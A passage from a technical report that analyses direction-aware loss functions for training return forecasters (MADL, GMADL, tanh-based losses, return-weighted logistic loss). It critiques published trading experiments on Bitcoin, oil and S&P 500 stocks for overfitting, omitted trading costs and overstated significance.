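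Weighting makes the training data noisier because a few large returns dominate. A sample of 100 outcomes of bet B carries about as much information as 29 equally weighted outcomes, by the standard formula that divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Weighting also does not reduce the problem of limited data, since the forecaster still buys bet B if its sample happens to contain too few losses.

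Weighting also does not remove the trouble with simple rules. The earlier example fitted a straight line at five points with expected returns of -1%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 2%. Least squares earned 0.7%, and the best line earned 0.9%. If returns always equal those expected values, the weighted hinge loss does find a best line, -1 + 2x, which has a loss of zero and earns 0.9%.

If noise puts each return 5 percentage points above or below its expected value with equal probability, the line with the lowest weighted hinge loss becomes -1 + 0.5x. It wrongly sells short at x = 1, and its forecast at x = 2 is exactly zero, so the rule stays out. The average profit is 0.6%, less than least squares earns. With noise, every x has both rises and falls, and the loss heavily penalises a forecast beyond ±1 on the days when its sign is wrong. The line therefore stays between -1 and 1, where the weighted hinge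 loss equals |r| - r·f. Minimising this loss maximises the profit of a trader who holds a position of size f, but the actual rule trades the full amount whenever it trades.

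## MADL and GMADL, losses that reward the right direction

The weighted losses from econometrics account for profit indirectly, by multiplying a convex curve by the size of the return. In *LSTM in Algorithmic Investment Strategies on BTC and S&P500 Index*, Michańków, Sakowski and Ślepaczuk (2022) instead used profit itself as the loss. They called this the Mean Absolute Directional Loss (MADL) and later proposed a smooth version, GMADL.

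### MADL is the decision loss

With f for the forecast and r for the return (the Warsaw papers write R̂ and R), MADL is the average over all days of

-sign(r·f)·|r|

Since sign(f·r) = sign(f)·sign(r) and sign(r)·|r| = r, each term of MADL equals -sign(f)·r. This is the decision loss of a trader who always buys or sells short with the full amount. If the forecast is +1% and the price rises 5%, the error under MAE is 4 percentage points, while MADL registers a gain of 5.

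A forecaster that minimised the expected MADL would get both test bets right. However, MADL is flat on both sides of f = 0, so gradient descent cannot find that minimum.

### The test on Bitcoin and crude oil

Michańków, Sakowski and Ślepaczuk (2023), in *Mean Absolute Directional Loss as a New Loss Function*, compared MADL with MAE on daily returns of Bitcoin and of USO, an exchange-traded fund that tracks crude oil. Their forecaster was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained it on four years of data, used the simple sign rule to trade on its forecasts for the following year, then moved the window forward a year and repeated.

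The developer uses a loss twice in this procedure, first to choose the hyperparameters (settings such as the network's size and learning rate) and then to train the network with them. The loss can differ between the two steps, and the study tried all four combinations. The ratio in the table is the compound annual return divided by the annualised standard deviation, which is similar to the Sharpe ratio.

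| Loss for hyperparameters | Loss for training | Bitcoin: annual return | Bitcoin: ratio | Bitcoin: trades | Oil: annual return | Oil: ratio | Oil: trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADL | MADL | 109.9% | 1.26 | 306 | 5.3% | 0.14 | 731 |
| MADL | MAE | 99.9% | 1.14 | 4 | -22.7% | -0.60 | 11 |
| MAE | MAE | 44.3% | 0.51 | 330 | -17.0% | -0.45 | 402 |
| MAE | MADL | 4.1% | 0.05 | 320 | 4.2% | 0.11 | 692 |
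| Buy and hold | | 91.3% | 1.04 | 2 | -10.6% | -0.28 | 2 |

Using MADL for both steps gave the best results on both assets. The mixed combinations are hard to interpret because the hyperparameters chosen for one loss can be useless for the other. The chosen learning rate was 2.15 under MADL and 0.0015 under MAE. A network trained on MAE with a learning rate of 2.15 traded Bitcoin only four times, so its 99.9% return is roughly the return from holding Bitcoin.

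The remaining comparison is MADL for both against MAE for both, each with its own hyperparameters. The ratios differ by 0.75 on Bitcoin and 0.59 on oil. The results cover about 11 years of Bitcoin and 15 of oil, so if the two strategies' returns were uncorrelated, the standard errors of these differences would be about 0.42 and 0.36, and each difference would be 1.5 to 2 standard errors. This is decent evidence for MADL over MAE, but MAE is a weak baseline because it can lead to the wrong decision even with unlimited data. The study did not include MSE.

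Michańków and colleagues also regressed each strategy's returns against buy-and-hold returns. The all-MADL strategy's excess return was clearly significant on Bitcoin (t = 4.0) but not on oil (t = 1.2).

### How a loss without a gradient was used in training

Michańków and colleagues say they used MADL both to tune the network's hyperparameters and to fit its weights. They trained the network for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. It is unclear how Adam could have improved the network using a loss whose gradient is zero.

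The same three researchers give more detail in *Hedging Properties of Algorithmic Investment Strategies using Long Short-Term Memory* (2023). They built the network in TensorFlow, which gives the sign function a gradient of zero everywhere. They used a learning rate of 0.5, which is very high for Adam, and kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest loss.

These settings suggest an explanation, though it is this report's inference and does not appear in the papers. The networks also had a small penalty on large weights, which does have a gradient. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, so even a tiny gradient can produce steps roughly as large as the learning rate. Most weights in a network of this size start out below 0.1, so steps of 0.5 or 2.15 move them far from their previous values, regardless of the returns. The checkpoint then keeps the most profitable of the 300 resulting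 networks.

If this is right, MADL served only to select hyperparameters and epochs, which needs no gradient, and the training itself was closer to trial and error than to gradient descent. That would also explain why tuning selected such extreme learning rates, since a random search tries a wider range of weights when its steps are bigger. The explanation fails if the code contained an unreported change that replaced the sign function with something smoother.

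Selecting this way risks overfitting. With four years of data, the Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.5, so the best of 300 independent worthless strategies would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.4. The figure is lower for successive epochs because they are not independent, but a good in-sample MADL is still weak evidence that a network has learned anything.

In the hedging study, networks trained this way traded five assets. By the same ratio, the LSTM beat buying and holding on Bitcoin (1.69 against 1.30) and natural gas (0.04 against -0.62). It did worse on gold (0.24 against 0.46) and wheat (0.05 against 0.22), and slightly worse on the S&P 500 (0.48 against 0.53). The same group used MADL and the checkpoint again in *Alternative Loss Function in Evaluation of Transformer Models* (Michańków, Sakowski and Ślepaczuk, 2025), which found that Transformers, the type of network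 behind large language models, did better than LSTMs on almost all of six assets. Both studies used only MADL, so they can't show whether another loss would have done worse.

### GMADL replaces the step with a sigmoid

In December 2024, Michańków and colleagues proposed the Generalized Mean Absolute Directional Loss (GMADL), partly to give MADL better numerical properties. For a single day it is

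-(σ(a·r·f) - 0.5)·|r|^b

where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(-v)) is the logistic curve from the previous section. When forecast and return have the same sign, the product r·f is positive, σ is above 0.5 and the loss is negative, which counts as a reward.

The parameter a sets the steepness of the sigmoid. As a grows, σ(a·r·f) - 0.5 approaches a step from -0.5 to +0.5, and with b = 1 the loss approaches half of MADL. The parameter b sets how much large returns count. With b = 0, only the direction matters once the sigmoid has levelled off. With b = 1 the weight is the size of the return, and with b = 2 it is the square of the return.

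However, the return appears in the formula twice, once as the weight |r|^b and once inside the sigmoid. The slope of the loss with respect to f shows the effect. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at zero, and the chain rule adds a factor of a·r, so near f = 0 the slope is

-(a/4)·r·|r|^b

This gradient is proportional to r, and so weights each day in proportion to its profit or loss, only when b = 0. With b = 1, it is 6.25 times as large for a 2.5% fall as for a 1% rise, although a buyer loses only 2.5 times as much from the fall as they gain from the rise. With b = 2, it is 15.6 times as large.

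The distortion partly reverses when forecasts are further from zero. Because r is inside the sigmoid, days with large returns reach the flat part of the curve first and stop affecting training, while days with small returns continue to affect it. The balance between the two depends on the size of the forecast. Multiplying the return by a sigmoid or tanh of the forecast alone would avoid both effects.

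### GMADL on the two test bets

Test bet A (+1% with probability 0.75, otherwise -2.5%) should be bought. Take b = 1, and write s(v) for σ(v) - 0.5 and u for a·(1%)·f. A forecaster that can only output a constant then has an expected reward, in percentage points, of

0.75·s(u) - 0.625·s(2.5u)

The coefficient 0.625 is the probability of a fall times its size, 0.25 × 2.5. By the author's calculation, the reward varies with u as follows:

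| u | Decision | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| -3 | Sell short | -0.027 |
| -0.8 | Sell short | 0.096 |
| 0 | Stay out | 0 |
| 0.8 | Buy | -0.096 |
| 3 | Buy | 0.027 |
| Very large | Buy | 0.0625 |

The reward peaks at about 0.096 near u = -0.8. Even the most extreme buy forecast gets only 0.0625, so minimizing GMADL leads to selling short a bet that should be bought, even with more data.

The peak occurs because r appears in two places. At u = -0.8 the curve is already fairly flat for the 2.5% falls, so the short position gets most of the reward available on those days. The curve is still steep for the 1% rises, so the loss function applies only part of the penalty for being wrong on those days. But the actual trading rule sells short with the full amount, so it loses the full 1% on three days out of four.

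Raising a does not fix this. The expected reward depends on a only through the product a·f, so doubling a just halves the best forecast and leaves its sign unchanged. (With a = 100 and returns written as fractions, the best forecast is about -0.8, or a predicted loss of 80%. The output of a GMADL forecaster should not be read as a return.)

A higher a can also change where training ends up. A forecast that starts above u = 0.8 is past the trough and drifts towards ever larger buys, while one that starts lower moves towards the wrong answer, which is to sell. A network's initial output is usually close to zero, so it learns to sell unless a is very large. If a is very large, the random initial weights help determine whether it learns to buy or sell.

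For test bet B with b = 1, the expected reward is 0.9·s(u) - 1.2·s(12u). It peaks at about 0.50 near u = -0.35, so the forecaster correctly sells short. The rare 12% fall is the reason to sell, so overweighting it strengthens the case for selling.

Other values of b move the errors around. The table separates the forecast with the highest expected reward from the one that gradient descent reaches when it starts near zero, again by the author's calculation:

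| b | Bet A, highest reward | Bet A, starting near zero | Bet B, highest reward | Bet B, starting near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buy | Buy | Buy (wrong) | Sell short |
| 0.8 | Buy | Sell short (wrong) | Sell short | Sell short |
| 1 | Sell short (wrong) | Sell short (wrong) | Sell short | Sell short |
| 2 | Sell short (wrong) | Sell short (wrong) | Sell short | Sell short |

No value of b gets all four entries right. With a start near zero, bet A needs b below about 0.2, while selling has the highest reward in bet B only if b is well above 0.5.

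### When the distortion matters

Both test bets are lopsided, with frequent small gains and rare large losses. If returns are symmetric around their mean, GMADL gives the right sign for any a and any b from zero upwards. For a positive forecast, the reward increases with the return, and a rise and a fall of the same size give equal and opposite rewards. When a symmetric distribution has a positive mean and the usual bell shape, a rise of any given size is at least as likely as an equal fall, so buying has a positive expected reward. GMADL is therefore Fisher consistent for such returns, and the problem is limited to skewed ones.

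Real returns can be skewed enough to matter. *Informer In Algorithmic Investment Strategies on High Frequency Bitcoin Data* (Stefaniuk and Ślepaczuk, 2025) covers six half-year test windows. In the fifth, Bitcoin rose by 44%, but its five-minute returns had a skewness of -3.84, and the worst was a fall of 8.7%.

They used a = 100 and b = 2. With b = 2, the pull near zero is proportional to r³. In the fifth window the average of r³ is negative (the author's calculation from their statistics), so a constant forecaster that starts near zero and trains on that window would begin by selling short an asset that gained 44%. The average is negative only because of the single fall of 8.7%, and over the other 51,839 intervals it is positive.

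Unlike a constant forecaster, a network with many inputs may learn to distinguish the conditions that precede crashes from those that precede rallies. But this learning is noisy when one interval can outweigh all the others in the loss. A trader who fears crashes may even welcome extra weight on them, although the loss then no longer measures average profit.

### Tests of GMADL

The abstract of the GMADL paper claims that the loss gives better results than MSE-type losses, regardless of asset class or model complexity. The paper's first version reports no experiments to support this and leaves the empirical work to a second version.

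In August 2026 Carlos Salas, a portfolio manager, reviewed what seems to be a later version of the GMADL paper, with experiments. His review appeared in *ML Research Focus*, a post on a forum of CFA UK, a professional body for investors. By his account, the experiments cover seven assets with a single Transformer model and compare it only with buying and holding. He objects that there is no direct comparison with MSE, MAE or MADL, no significance test and no explicit model of transaction costs.

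The most informative published comparison is the Bitcoin study by Stefaniuk and Ślepaczuk. They trained the Informer, a Transformer designed for long sequences, on data at intervals of 5, 15 and 30 minutes from August 2019 to July 2024. For each interval, they trained separate models with GMADL, RMSE and a quantile loss, which makes the model predict a range of possible returns rather than one number. They chose each model's hyperparameters by trying 30 random combinations in the first window and keeping the one that performed best on that model's own loss.

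The decision rule was more complex than the sign rule. It opened and closed long and short positions when the forecast crossed set thresholds, which the researchers chose based on trading results on validation data. Each change of position cost 0.1%. The test period lasted almost three years.

| Strategy | 30 minutes: return | 30 minutes: ratio | 15 minutes: return | 15 minutes: ratio | 5 minutes: return | 5 minutes: ratio |
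|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMADL | 31.8% | 0.87 | 49.7% | 0.94 | 115.9% | 2.13 |
| RMSE | 40.4% | 0.80 | 14.9% | 0.43 | -13.9% | -0.92 |
| Quantile loss | -14.5% | -0.39 | -1.9% | -0.05 | -1.5% | -0.03 |
| Buy and hold | 13.1% | 0.24 | 13.1% | 0.23 | 13.1% | 0.23 |

At 30 minutes, GMADL and RMSE performed about equally well, and a simple rule based on the relative strength index, a decades-old indicator of price momentum, beat both with a ratio of 1.44. At 5 minutes, GMADL was far ahead, beating every other strategy in five of the six windows and turning 1 unit of money into 9.7.

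But the thresholds explain much of the gap between GMADL and RMSE. The lowest available threshold was a predicted return of 0.1%, while five-minute returns have a standard deviation of only 0.22%. A model trained on squared error shrinks its forecasts towards zero when returns are mostly noise. For its forecasts to have a standard deviation of even 0.1%, their correlation with returns would have to be about 0.46, which is unrealistically high for a market. The RMSE model therefore made no trades in four of the six windows. Most of its loss came from the fifth window, when it was short 57% of the time while Bitcoin rose.

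GMADL puts no such limit on the size of its forecasts. If returns entered the loss as fractions, then with a = 100, a return of 0.2% and a forecast of 0.5%, the input to the sigmoid is 0.001. The curve is almost a straight line there, so larger forecasts bring larger rewards, and the forecasts can grow until they cross the thresholds. A fairer test would have scaled the thresholds to each model's forecasts. The five-minute result shows that GMADL works better with this set of thresholds, but it is only weak evidence of which model had the better signal.

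The result is also fragile. Stefaniuk and Ślepaczuk repeated the five-minute GMADL test with other settings:

| Change | Ratio |
|---|---|
| None (six test windows, about six months of validation data) | 2.13 |
| Three months of validation data | 0.68 |
| Nine months of validation data | 1.68 |
| Twelve months of validation data | 1.04 |
| Three test windows | 0.90 |
| Twelve test windows | 0.52 |

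The five variants had an average ratio of 0.96. Each beat buying and holding, which had a ratio of 0.23, but did worse than the original. Stefaniuk and Ślepaczuk acknowledge that the original performance may have been "an isolated event" caused by the number of windows. They did not repeat the RMSE strategy under the same changes, so we can't tell from these variants which loss is better.

Their significance test also overstates the evidence, giving a t-statistic of 376 for GMADL against buying and holding. The formula treats the error in an annualised ratio as if it shrank with the number of five-minute intervals, but it shrinks with the number of years, and there were only three. Calculated from average rather than compound returns, the Sharpe ratios are about 1.7 for GMADL and 0.5 for Bitcoin. If the two return series were uncorrelated, which is plausible for a strategy that was long and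 short about equally often, the difference is about one and a half standard errors.

The GMADL paper also claims that the loss leads models to trade less often. The formula includes neither trading costs nor the previous position, so it does not directly penalize trades. In the Bitcoin study, the GMADL strategy made 811 trades on 30-minute data and 846 on 5-minute data, while the RMSE strategy made 34 and 16. The quantile strategy made more trades than either.

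Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk (2026), in *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure*, forecast three-second returns of five cryptocurrencies from the orders waiting on an exchange. According to the methods section, they trained the models, which are ensembles of decision trees, on squared error and used GMADL only to select among them, although the abstract describes a "direction-aware GMADL objective". The study's profits are therefore not evidence about GMADL as a training loss, but they may bear on how to choose a model after training.

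Ślepaczuk co-authored the GMADL paper, the Informer study and the microstructure study. An independent test would ideally train the same network with GMADL, MSE and a return-weighted logistic loss, give each trained version a decision rule scaled to its own forecasts, and repeat the training from several random starts.

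## Replacing the buy-or-sell sign with a tanh curve

GMADL can favour the wrong trade because the return appears inside its curve. A simpler loss keeps the return outside. For one asset, replacing the sign in the decision loss -sign(f)·r with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve that climbs from -1 to +1, gives

-tanh(γf)·r

With a steepness of γ = 10 and forecasts in percent, a forecast of 0.1% gives a position of 0.76, and a forecast of 0.5% gives 0.9999.

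*Transformer Based Time-Series Forecasting For Stock* (Li, Schulwolf and Miikkulainen, 2025) defines a sign version and a tanh version of the loss for a network that forecasts one oil company's stock an hour ahead. The sign version, "Stock Direction", assumes that every trade uses the full amount, while "Stock Tanh" assumes that only the fraction given by the tanh curve is invested. *A Learnable Wavelet Transformer for Long-Short Equity Trading and Risk-Adjusted Return Optimization* (2026) uses the same two losses.

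### The gradient and where it vanishes

The slope of tanh(v) is 1 - tanh²(v), so by the chain rule the gradient of the loss with respect to f is

-γ·r·(1 - tanh²(γf))

The factor r means that each day pulls on the forecast in proportion to the money at stake. The last factor depends only on the forecast. With γ = 10, it is 1 at f = 0, 0.42 at f = 0.1 and about 0.0002 at f = 0.5. The table shows the size of the whole gradient for a return of 1%:

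| Forecast f | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 4.2 |
| 0.2% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 0.5% | 0.79 | 0.0018 |
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.00000008 |

When the position is already close to +1 or -1, the tanh curve is saturated, so a small change in the forecast barely moves the position. A steep curve gives a stronger gradient near the threshold and almost none elsewhere.

This can help a simple model. In the earlier example with five values of x, the least-squares line wrongly sold short at x = 1 because it predicted -0.1% there, and profit had no gradient to correct the mistake. Under the tanh loss with γ = 10, the factor is 0.42 at x = 1 and at most 0.0002 at the other four values, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the one wrong decision. Gradient descent raises the line until it buys at x = 1, which increases the average profit from 0.7% to 0.9%.

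Noise in the returns does not change this result, given enough data. The loss is linear in r, so noise that averages to zero leaves its expected value unchanged. The weighted hinge loss does not have this property.

Saturation does harm when a forecast is both wrong and far from zero. By the author's calculation, a constant forecaster that has to learn to sell test bet B short needs almost 2,000 times as many small steps to reach zero from f = 0.5 as from f = 0.1. The gradient of squared error, by contrast, grows with the distance between forecast and outcome. The problem also occurs in practice, and the next section covers a network whose gradients collapsed under a tanh loss.

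### The right sign, but no useful size

For a forecaster that outputs a constant f, the expected loss is -tanh(γf) times the mean return. On test bet A, the mean is positive, so the loss falls as f rises and the forecaster buys. The mean is negative on bet B, so the forecaster lowers f to reduce the loss and sells short. Both decisions are right for any γ and any starting point. The same argument applies at each x separately, so the tanh loss is Fisher consistent for the sign rule, and skewed returns do not lead to wrong decisions as they can with GMADL.

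However, the loss has no minimum at any finite forecast. A mean return of 0.01% and one of 10% both send f to infinity, and late in training with γ = 10, doubling the mean return adds only about 0.035 to a constant forecast. The output therefore no longer predicts the size of the return. It is also a poor measure of confidence, because a sample of bet B with too few losses sends f to infinity in the wrong direction.

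In *A Tunable Loss Function for Binary Classification*, Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019) use a parameter α to connect the logistic loss (α = 1) to an S-shaped loss of this kind (α = ∞) for up-or-down labels. If η is the probability of a rise, the best forecast is α·log(η/(1 - η)). With η = 0.75, that is 1.10 for the logistic loss, 2.20 for α = 2 and infinite for the S-shaped loss. They also note that the loss's slopes get smaller as α grows, which makes the best forecast harder to find.

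Li and colleagues wanted tanh to choose how much of the portfolio to invest, but training with a loss function based on average profit always leads to investing the full amount eventually. One version of their loss function multiplies daily results instead of adding them, which penalises large losses more and can justify a partial position. The author calculates that even this version leads to investing the full amount on the two test bets.

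Even when a forecaster doesn't reach the minimum loss, the regret of its sign rule is at most twice its excess loss. If the forecast has the wrong sign, the smooth position is at least one unit from the best one, so the excess loss is at least the absolute mean return. The regret in that case is twice the absolute mean return. The bound is linear, like that of the hinge loss.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) extends such a bound to linear models with limits on their weights. For up-or-down labels, the excess decision error is at most the excess loss divided by tanh(kB), where k is the steepness of the curve and B is the largest intercept the model may use. The excess loss is measured from the lowest loss the model could reach at each x separately. With B = 0.1, the divisor is 0.76 for k = 10 and 0.10 for k = 1, so a flatter curve gives a weaker guarantee.

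### A smooth position as a randomised decision

A trader who buys with probability (1 + tanh(γf))/2 and otherwise sells short has an average position of tanh(γf). At f = 0.1 and γ = 10, this trader buys 88% of the time and sells short 12%, for an average position of 0.76. Minimising the tanh loss therefore maximises the expected profit of a trader who always trades at full size but chooses the direction partly at random.

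Yang and Aamodt (2025) prove an equivalent result in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, which studies networks whose weights can take only a few values. They show that tanh(x) is the average of sign(x + noise) when the noise follows a logistic distribution. For γ = 10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.09 percentage points. A forecast of 0.01% then has only a 55% chance of leading to a buy, so moving correct forecasts further from zero lowers the loss.

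The smooth position and the randomised trader are equivalent only in average profit. At f = 0.1 on test bet A, both earn about 0.095% on average, but the standard deviation of profit is 1.15% for the smooth position and 1.52% for the randomised trader. A loss that includes risk, such as one based on the Sharpe ratio, would have different values for the two.

Yang and Aamodt also describe the straight-through estimator, which uses the hard sign to compute the loss and the slope of a smooth curve to compute the gradient. With one asset and no trading costs, it gives the same gradient as the tanh loss, because profit is linear in the position.

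### Four losses for a portfolio of stocks

In *Directly Learning Stock Trading Strategies Through Profit Guided Loss Functions*, Kar, Rajakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested replacing sign with tanh on many stocks at once. Their networks output trading decisions instead of return forecasts. The last layer has one output, O, for each stock, and a tanh keeps it between -1 and 1. The sign of O determines whether to buy the stock or sell it short, and the stock's share of the budget, w, is |O| divided by the sum of all the |O|s. An optional extra output, the hold node, sets money aside.

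Kar and colleagues propose four losses, which they call StockLoss and three variants. Write d for the change in a stock's return from one day to the next. Without the hold node, the losses are:

- **Loss 1:** -Σ w·d·sign(O)
- **Loss 2:** 1 - Σ w·(d/d_max)·sign(O), where d_max is the largest d of any stock that day
- **Loss 3:** 1 - √(Σ w·(d/d_max)²)
- **Loss 4:** 1 - Σ |O|·d·sign(O) / Σ |O|·d

They found that loss 1 produced volatile strategies, and they designed the others to stabilise it. A small example, calculated by the author, shows how differently the formulas behave. One stock has d = 1, another has d = -3, and the network puts half the budget into each:

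| | Buy the first, short the second (right) | Short the first, buy the second (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss 1 | -2 | 2 |
| Loss 2 | -1 | 3 |
| Loss 3 | -1.24 | -1.24 |
| Loss 4 | 3 | -1 |

Training minimises the loss, so losses 1 and 2 favour the right trade. Loss 4 favours the wrong one because its denominator is negative here, which reverses the ranking. Loss 3 is the same for both trades because squaring d removes its sign and the formula contains no sign(O).

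The target d is also questionable. A position held over tomorrow earns tomorrow's return, but d is tomorrow's return minus today's. If a stock rose 2% today and has an expected return of 0.1% tomorrow, the expected d is -1.9%, so loss 1 favours selling short a stock that the trader should buy.

Kar and colleagues also trained versions that use price changes, which do have the same sign as the profit from buying. If the target had been the main problem, switching to price changes should have helped loss 1. But in the 2023 test, the price-change versions earned more than the return versions in only 4 of 12 comparisons.

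As printed, the formulas add the hold node's value directly to the reward, so holding the whole budget can earn a reward of 1. By comparison, a two-percentage-point change in a stock's return counts for only 0.02 in loss 1 if returns are fractions. Under loss 2, where d_max limits what investing can earn, five of the six smoothed networks with a hold node made exactly 0% in 2023. Kar and colleagues suggest that these networks learned not to trade in order to avoid losses, but the reward for holding would be enough to cause this on its own.

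### What the tanh replaced

Kar and colleagues replaced sign(O) with tanh(10·O) in all the losses with a sign term. They argue that the sign function makes the gradient jump at zero, so a network cannot learn effectively from the original loss.

But loss 1 never had the flat steps of the one-asset decision loss. The share w contains |O|, and |O|·sign(O) equals O, which passes through zero without a jump. The paper's derivation also shows that the loss is roughly linear in each output. The gradient does jump at zero because of the absolute values in the denominator of w, but MAE has a similar kink, and networks routinely train on it.

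The smoothed version replaces O with |O|·tanh(10·O). Ignoring the denominator, the original has a slope of 1 everywhere, while the smoothed version has a slope of 0 at O = 0, about 0.2 at O = 0.01 and 1.18 at O = 0.1. In loss 1, tanh therefore removes most of the gradient near zero, whereas with one asset and full-sized trades it creates a gradient near the threshold where there was none. Outputs close to zero in loss 1 then tend to stay there, which might usefully filter out weak signals, although the experiments do not test this.

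Loss 3 has no sign term as printed, so it is unclear what Kar and colleagues smoothed. Their code may contain a sign term that the formula omits. If it doesn't, the smooth and non-smooth versions of loss 3 are identical, and any difference between their results is due to chance.

### Smooth against non-smooth

Kar and colleagues used daily records of 50 S&P 500 companies covering about 30 years. They tested on 2021, 2022 and 2023 separately, each time using the year before for validation and all earlier years for training. They tried six architectures: the Transformers DeformTime, Crossformer and Autoformer, the convolutional network TimesNet, the recurrent network P-sLSTM and the much simpler DLinear. Each network took 96 days of data as input and trained for 100 epochs. They repeated each training run ten times and reported the run that did best in the validation year.

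The comparison of sign and tanh covers only 2023. The averages below are the author's, taken over the six architectures with returns as the target:

| Loss | Hold node | Average profit with sign | Average profit with tanh | Architectures where tanh earned more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2.1% | 5.2% | 4 |
| 1 | No | 4.7% | 7.1% | 5 |
| 2 | Yes | -0.5% | 1.0% | 3 (2 ties) |
| 2 | No | 0.6% | 3.5% | 4 |
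| 3 | Yes | 4.4% | 20.3% | 6 |
| 3 | No | 9.8% | 10.8% | 5 |
| 4 | Yes | 2.2% | 6.7% | 5 |
| 4 | No | 3.2% | 3.9% | 4 |

Tanh did better than the sign in 36 of 48 cases and worse in 10. The largest shortfall was for DLinear with loss 3 and no hold node, which earned 10.28% with tanh and 27.60% with the sign. Autoformer with loss 1 and no hold node dropped from 8.08% to 0.15%.

In Kar and colleagues' results, average profit over all 48 cases rose from 3.3% to 7.3% with smoothing, or from 2.0% to 4.6% leaving out loss 3. This conflicts with their remark that smoothing's more stable training came at the cost of some profit. However, buying and holding the same stocks earned 27.77% that year, and only two of the 96 networks compared beat it.

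For loss 3, they also compared the smooth and non-smooth versions with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. The p-values were 0.03 for P-sLSTM, 0.04 for DeformTime, TimesNet and DLinear, 0.11 for Crossformer and 0.19 for Autoformer. Four of the six are below 0.05, compared with an average of 0.3 expected by chance. None is below 0.0083, the threshold after a standard correction for six tests.

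The tests also don't show whether the results would hold in other years. The ten training runs start from different random weights, but all trade the same stocks in the same year, so repeating the training does not average out that year's market luck. All six p-values are for the one loss whose formula needs no smoothing.

### Profits of 50% and the question of costs

The headline results come from loss 3 with tanh and price changes. Kar and colleagues compared them with five methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Their summary mostly shows whichever hold setting earned more in the test year, which a trader could not have known in advance. The table separates the two settings for two architectures:

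| Strategy | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 36.1% | -20.6% | 27.8% |
| Best reinforcement learning method each year | 43.0% | 2.8% | 41.0% |
| Crossformer, hold node | 0.7% | -0.1% | 51.4% |
| Crossformer, no hold node | 48.6% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| DLinear, hold node | 50.9% | 0.0% | 34.7% |
| DLinear, no hold node | 4.2% | 53.9% | 39.1% |

The summary lists 50.9%, 53.9% and 39.1% for DLinear, but neither setting produced all three figures. Crossformer without a hold node did well in every year, as did TimesNet, with 46.8%, 50.1% and 49.9%.

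Two very different networks earned close to 50% in each of three years, while the market rose, fell and rose again. This consistency is hard to explain, especially because the loss, as printed, trains them to predict which stocks will move most but not in which direction. Kar and colleagues do not explain how they calculated profit from the daily positions, so the figures need an independent check before anyone attributes them to the tanh.

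The paper also doesn't mention trading costs. Its networks choose new positions every day, and it describes the setting as day trading. Opening and closing the whole portfolio daily at 0.1% per trade would cost 0.2% a day, or about 50% over a year of 252 trading days, which would wipe out the entire profit. The real cost could be far lower if positions changed slowly, but the paper doesn't report how much the networks traded.

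The results for the reinforcement learning methods may include trading costs. Kar and colleagues ran these methods with the default settings of FinRL, an open-source trading library, and the FinRL Contest documentation describes a charge of 0.1% on each purchase or sale. If the defaults included that charge, the comparison favoured the new losses.

How trading costs are modeled can reverse the ranking of two methods. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, trained two of the same methods, PPO and TD3, on stocks from the NASDAQ 100. With a flat cost of 0.1%, PPO returned 34% and TD3 24% on new data. When the cost per share instead grew with order size, PPO returned 25% and TD3 30%.

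A training loss can include such costs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, Moody and Saffell (1998) subtracted a charge from profit each time the position changed, and tested their system at a cost of 0.5%. In *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading*, Khubiyev, Semenov and colleagues (2025) added a penalty on turnover, the total change in positions from one day to the next. With a tanh position, the charge is a constant times the absolute change in tanh(γf) since the previous day, which has a usable gradient near the threshold.

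Whether test bet A is worth making depends on the trading charge. Buying earns 0.125% a day on average, so a trader who stays long recovers the one-off charge of 0.1% within a day, but one who buys and sells again every day pays 0.2% in charges and loses 0.075% a day.

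## Training on soft buy and sell labels

A network trained on the tanh loss can get stuck when its output is wrong and far from zero, because the curve is flat there. In *A Learnable Wavelet Transformer for Long-Short Equity Trading and Risk-Adjusted Return Optimization*, Li, Cheng, Zhang and Liu had this problem with WaveLSFormer, a Transformer that first splits hourly returns into slow and fast components. To replace the tanh loss, they considered a logistic loss that weights each hour by the size of its return, but chose to train the network on soft labels, numbers between 0 and 1 that express how strongly each return favoured buying.

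The two replacement losses convert the network's output f into a position of 2σ(f) - 1, where σ is the logistic function, so f is no longer a predicted return. When σ(f) = 0.5, the position is zero.

### The gradient collapse

Li, Cheng and colleagues use the tanh loss -exp(Σ tanh(f)·r), summed over the hours in a training batch, where f is the model's output and r is the log return for each hour. The exponential converts the summed log returns into the growth of the trader's capital. It multiplies every hour's gradient by the same number, so each gradient still contains the factor 1 - tanh²(f), which approaches zero for large positive or negative outputs.

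In the paper's training runs, the gradient often collapsed towards zero, after which the network stopped improving. Starting with too low a learning rate made this more likely. The paper gives no trading results for the tanh loss, so the collapse's effect on trading is unknown. Correct outputs grow without limit under this loss, which makes the gradient fade when training succeeds too, so a vanishing gradient does not prove that the network makes bad decisions.

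### Weighting each hour by its return

The first replacement is a weighted loss, equal to -|r|·log σ(f) after a rise and -|r|·log(1 - σ(f)) after a fall. It is flat only where the output is already right. After a rise, its gradient is -|r|·(1 - σ(f)). At f = -5, which is badly wrong, the factor 1 - σ(f) is 0.993, while the corresponding factor for tanh is 0.00018.

This is the return-weighted logistic loss from the section on maximum score, which gave the right decision on both test bets. To see where its outputs come from, let G be a buyer's expected gain, counting falls as zero, and L the buyer's expected loss, counting rises as zero. A forecaster that can only output a constant has an expected loss of

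-G·log σ(f) - L·log(1 - σ(f))

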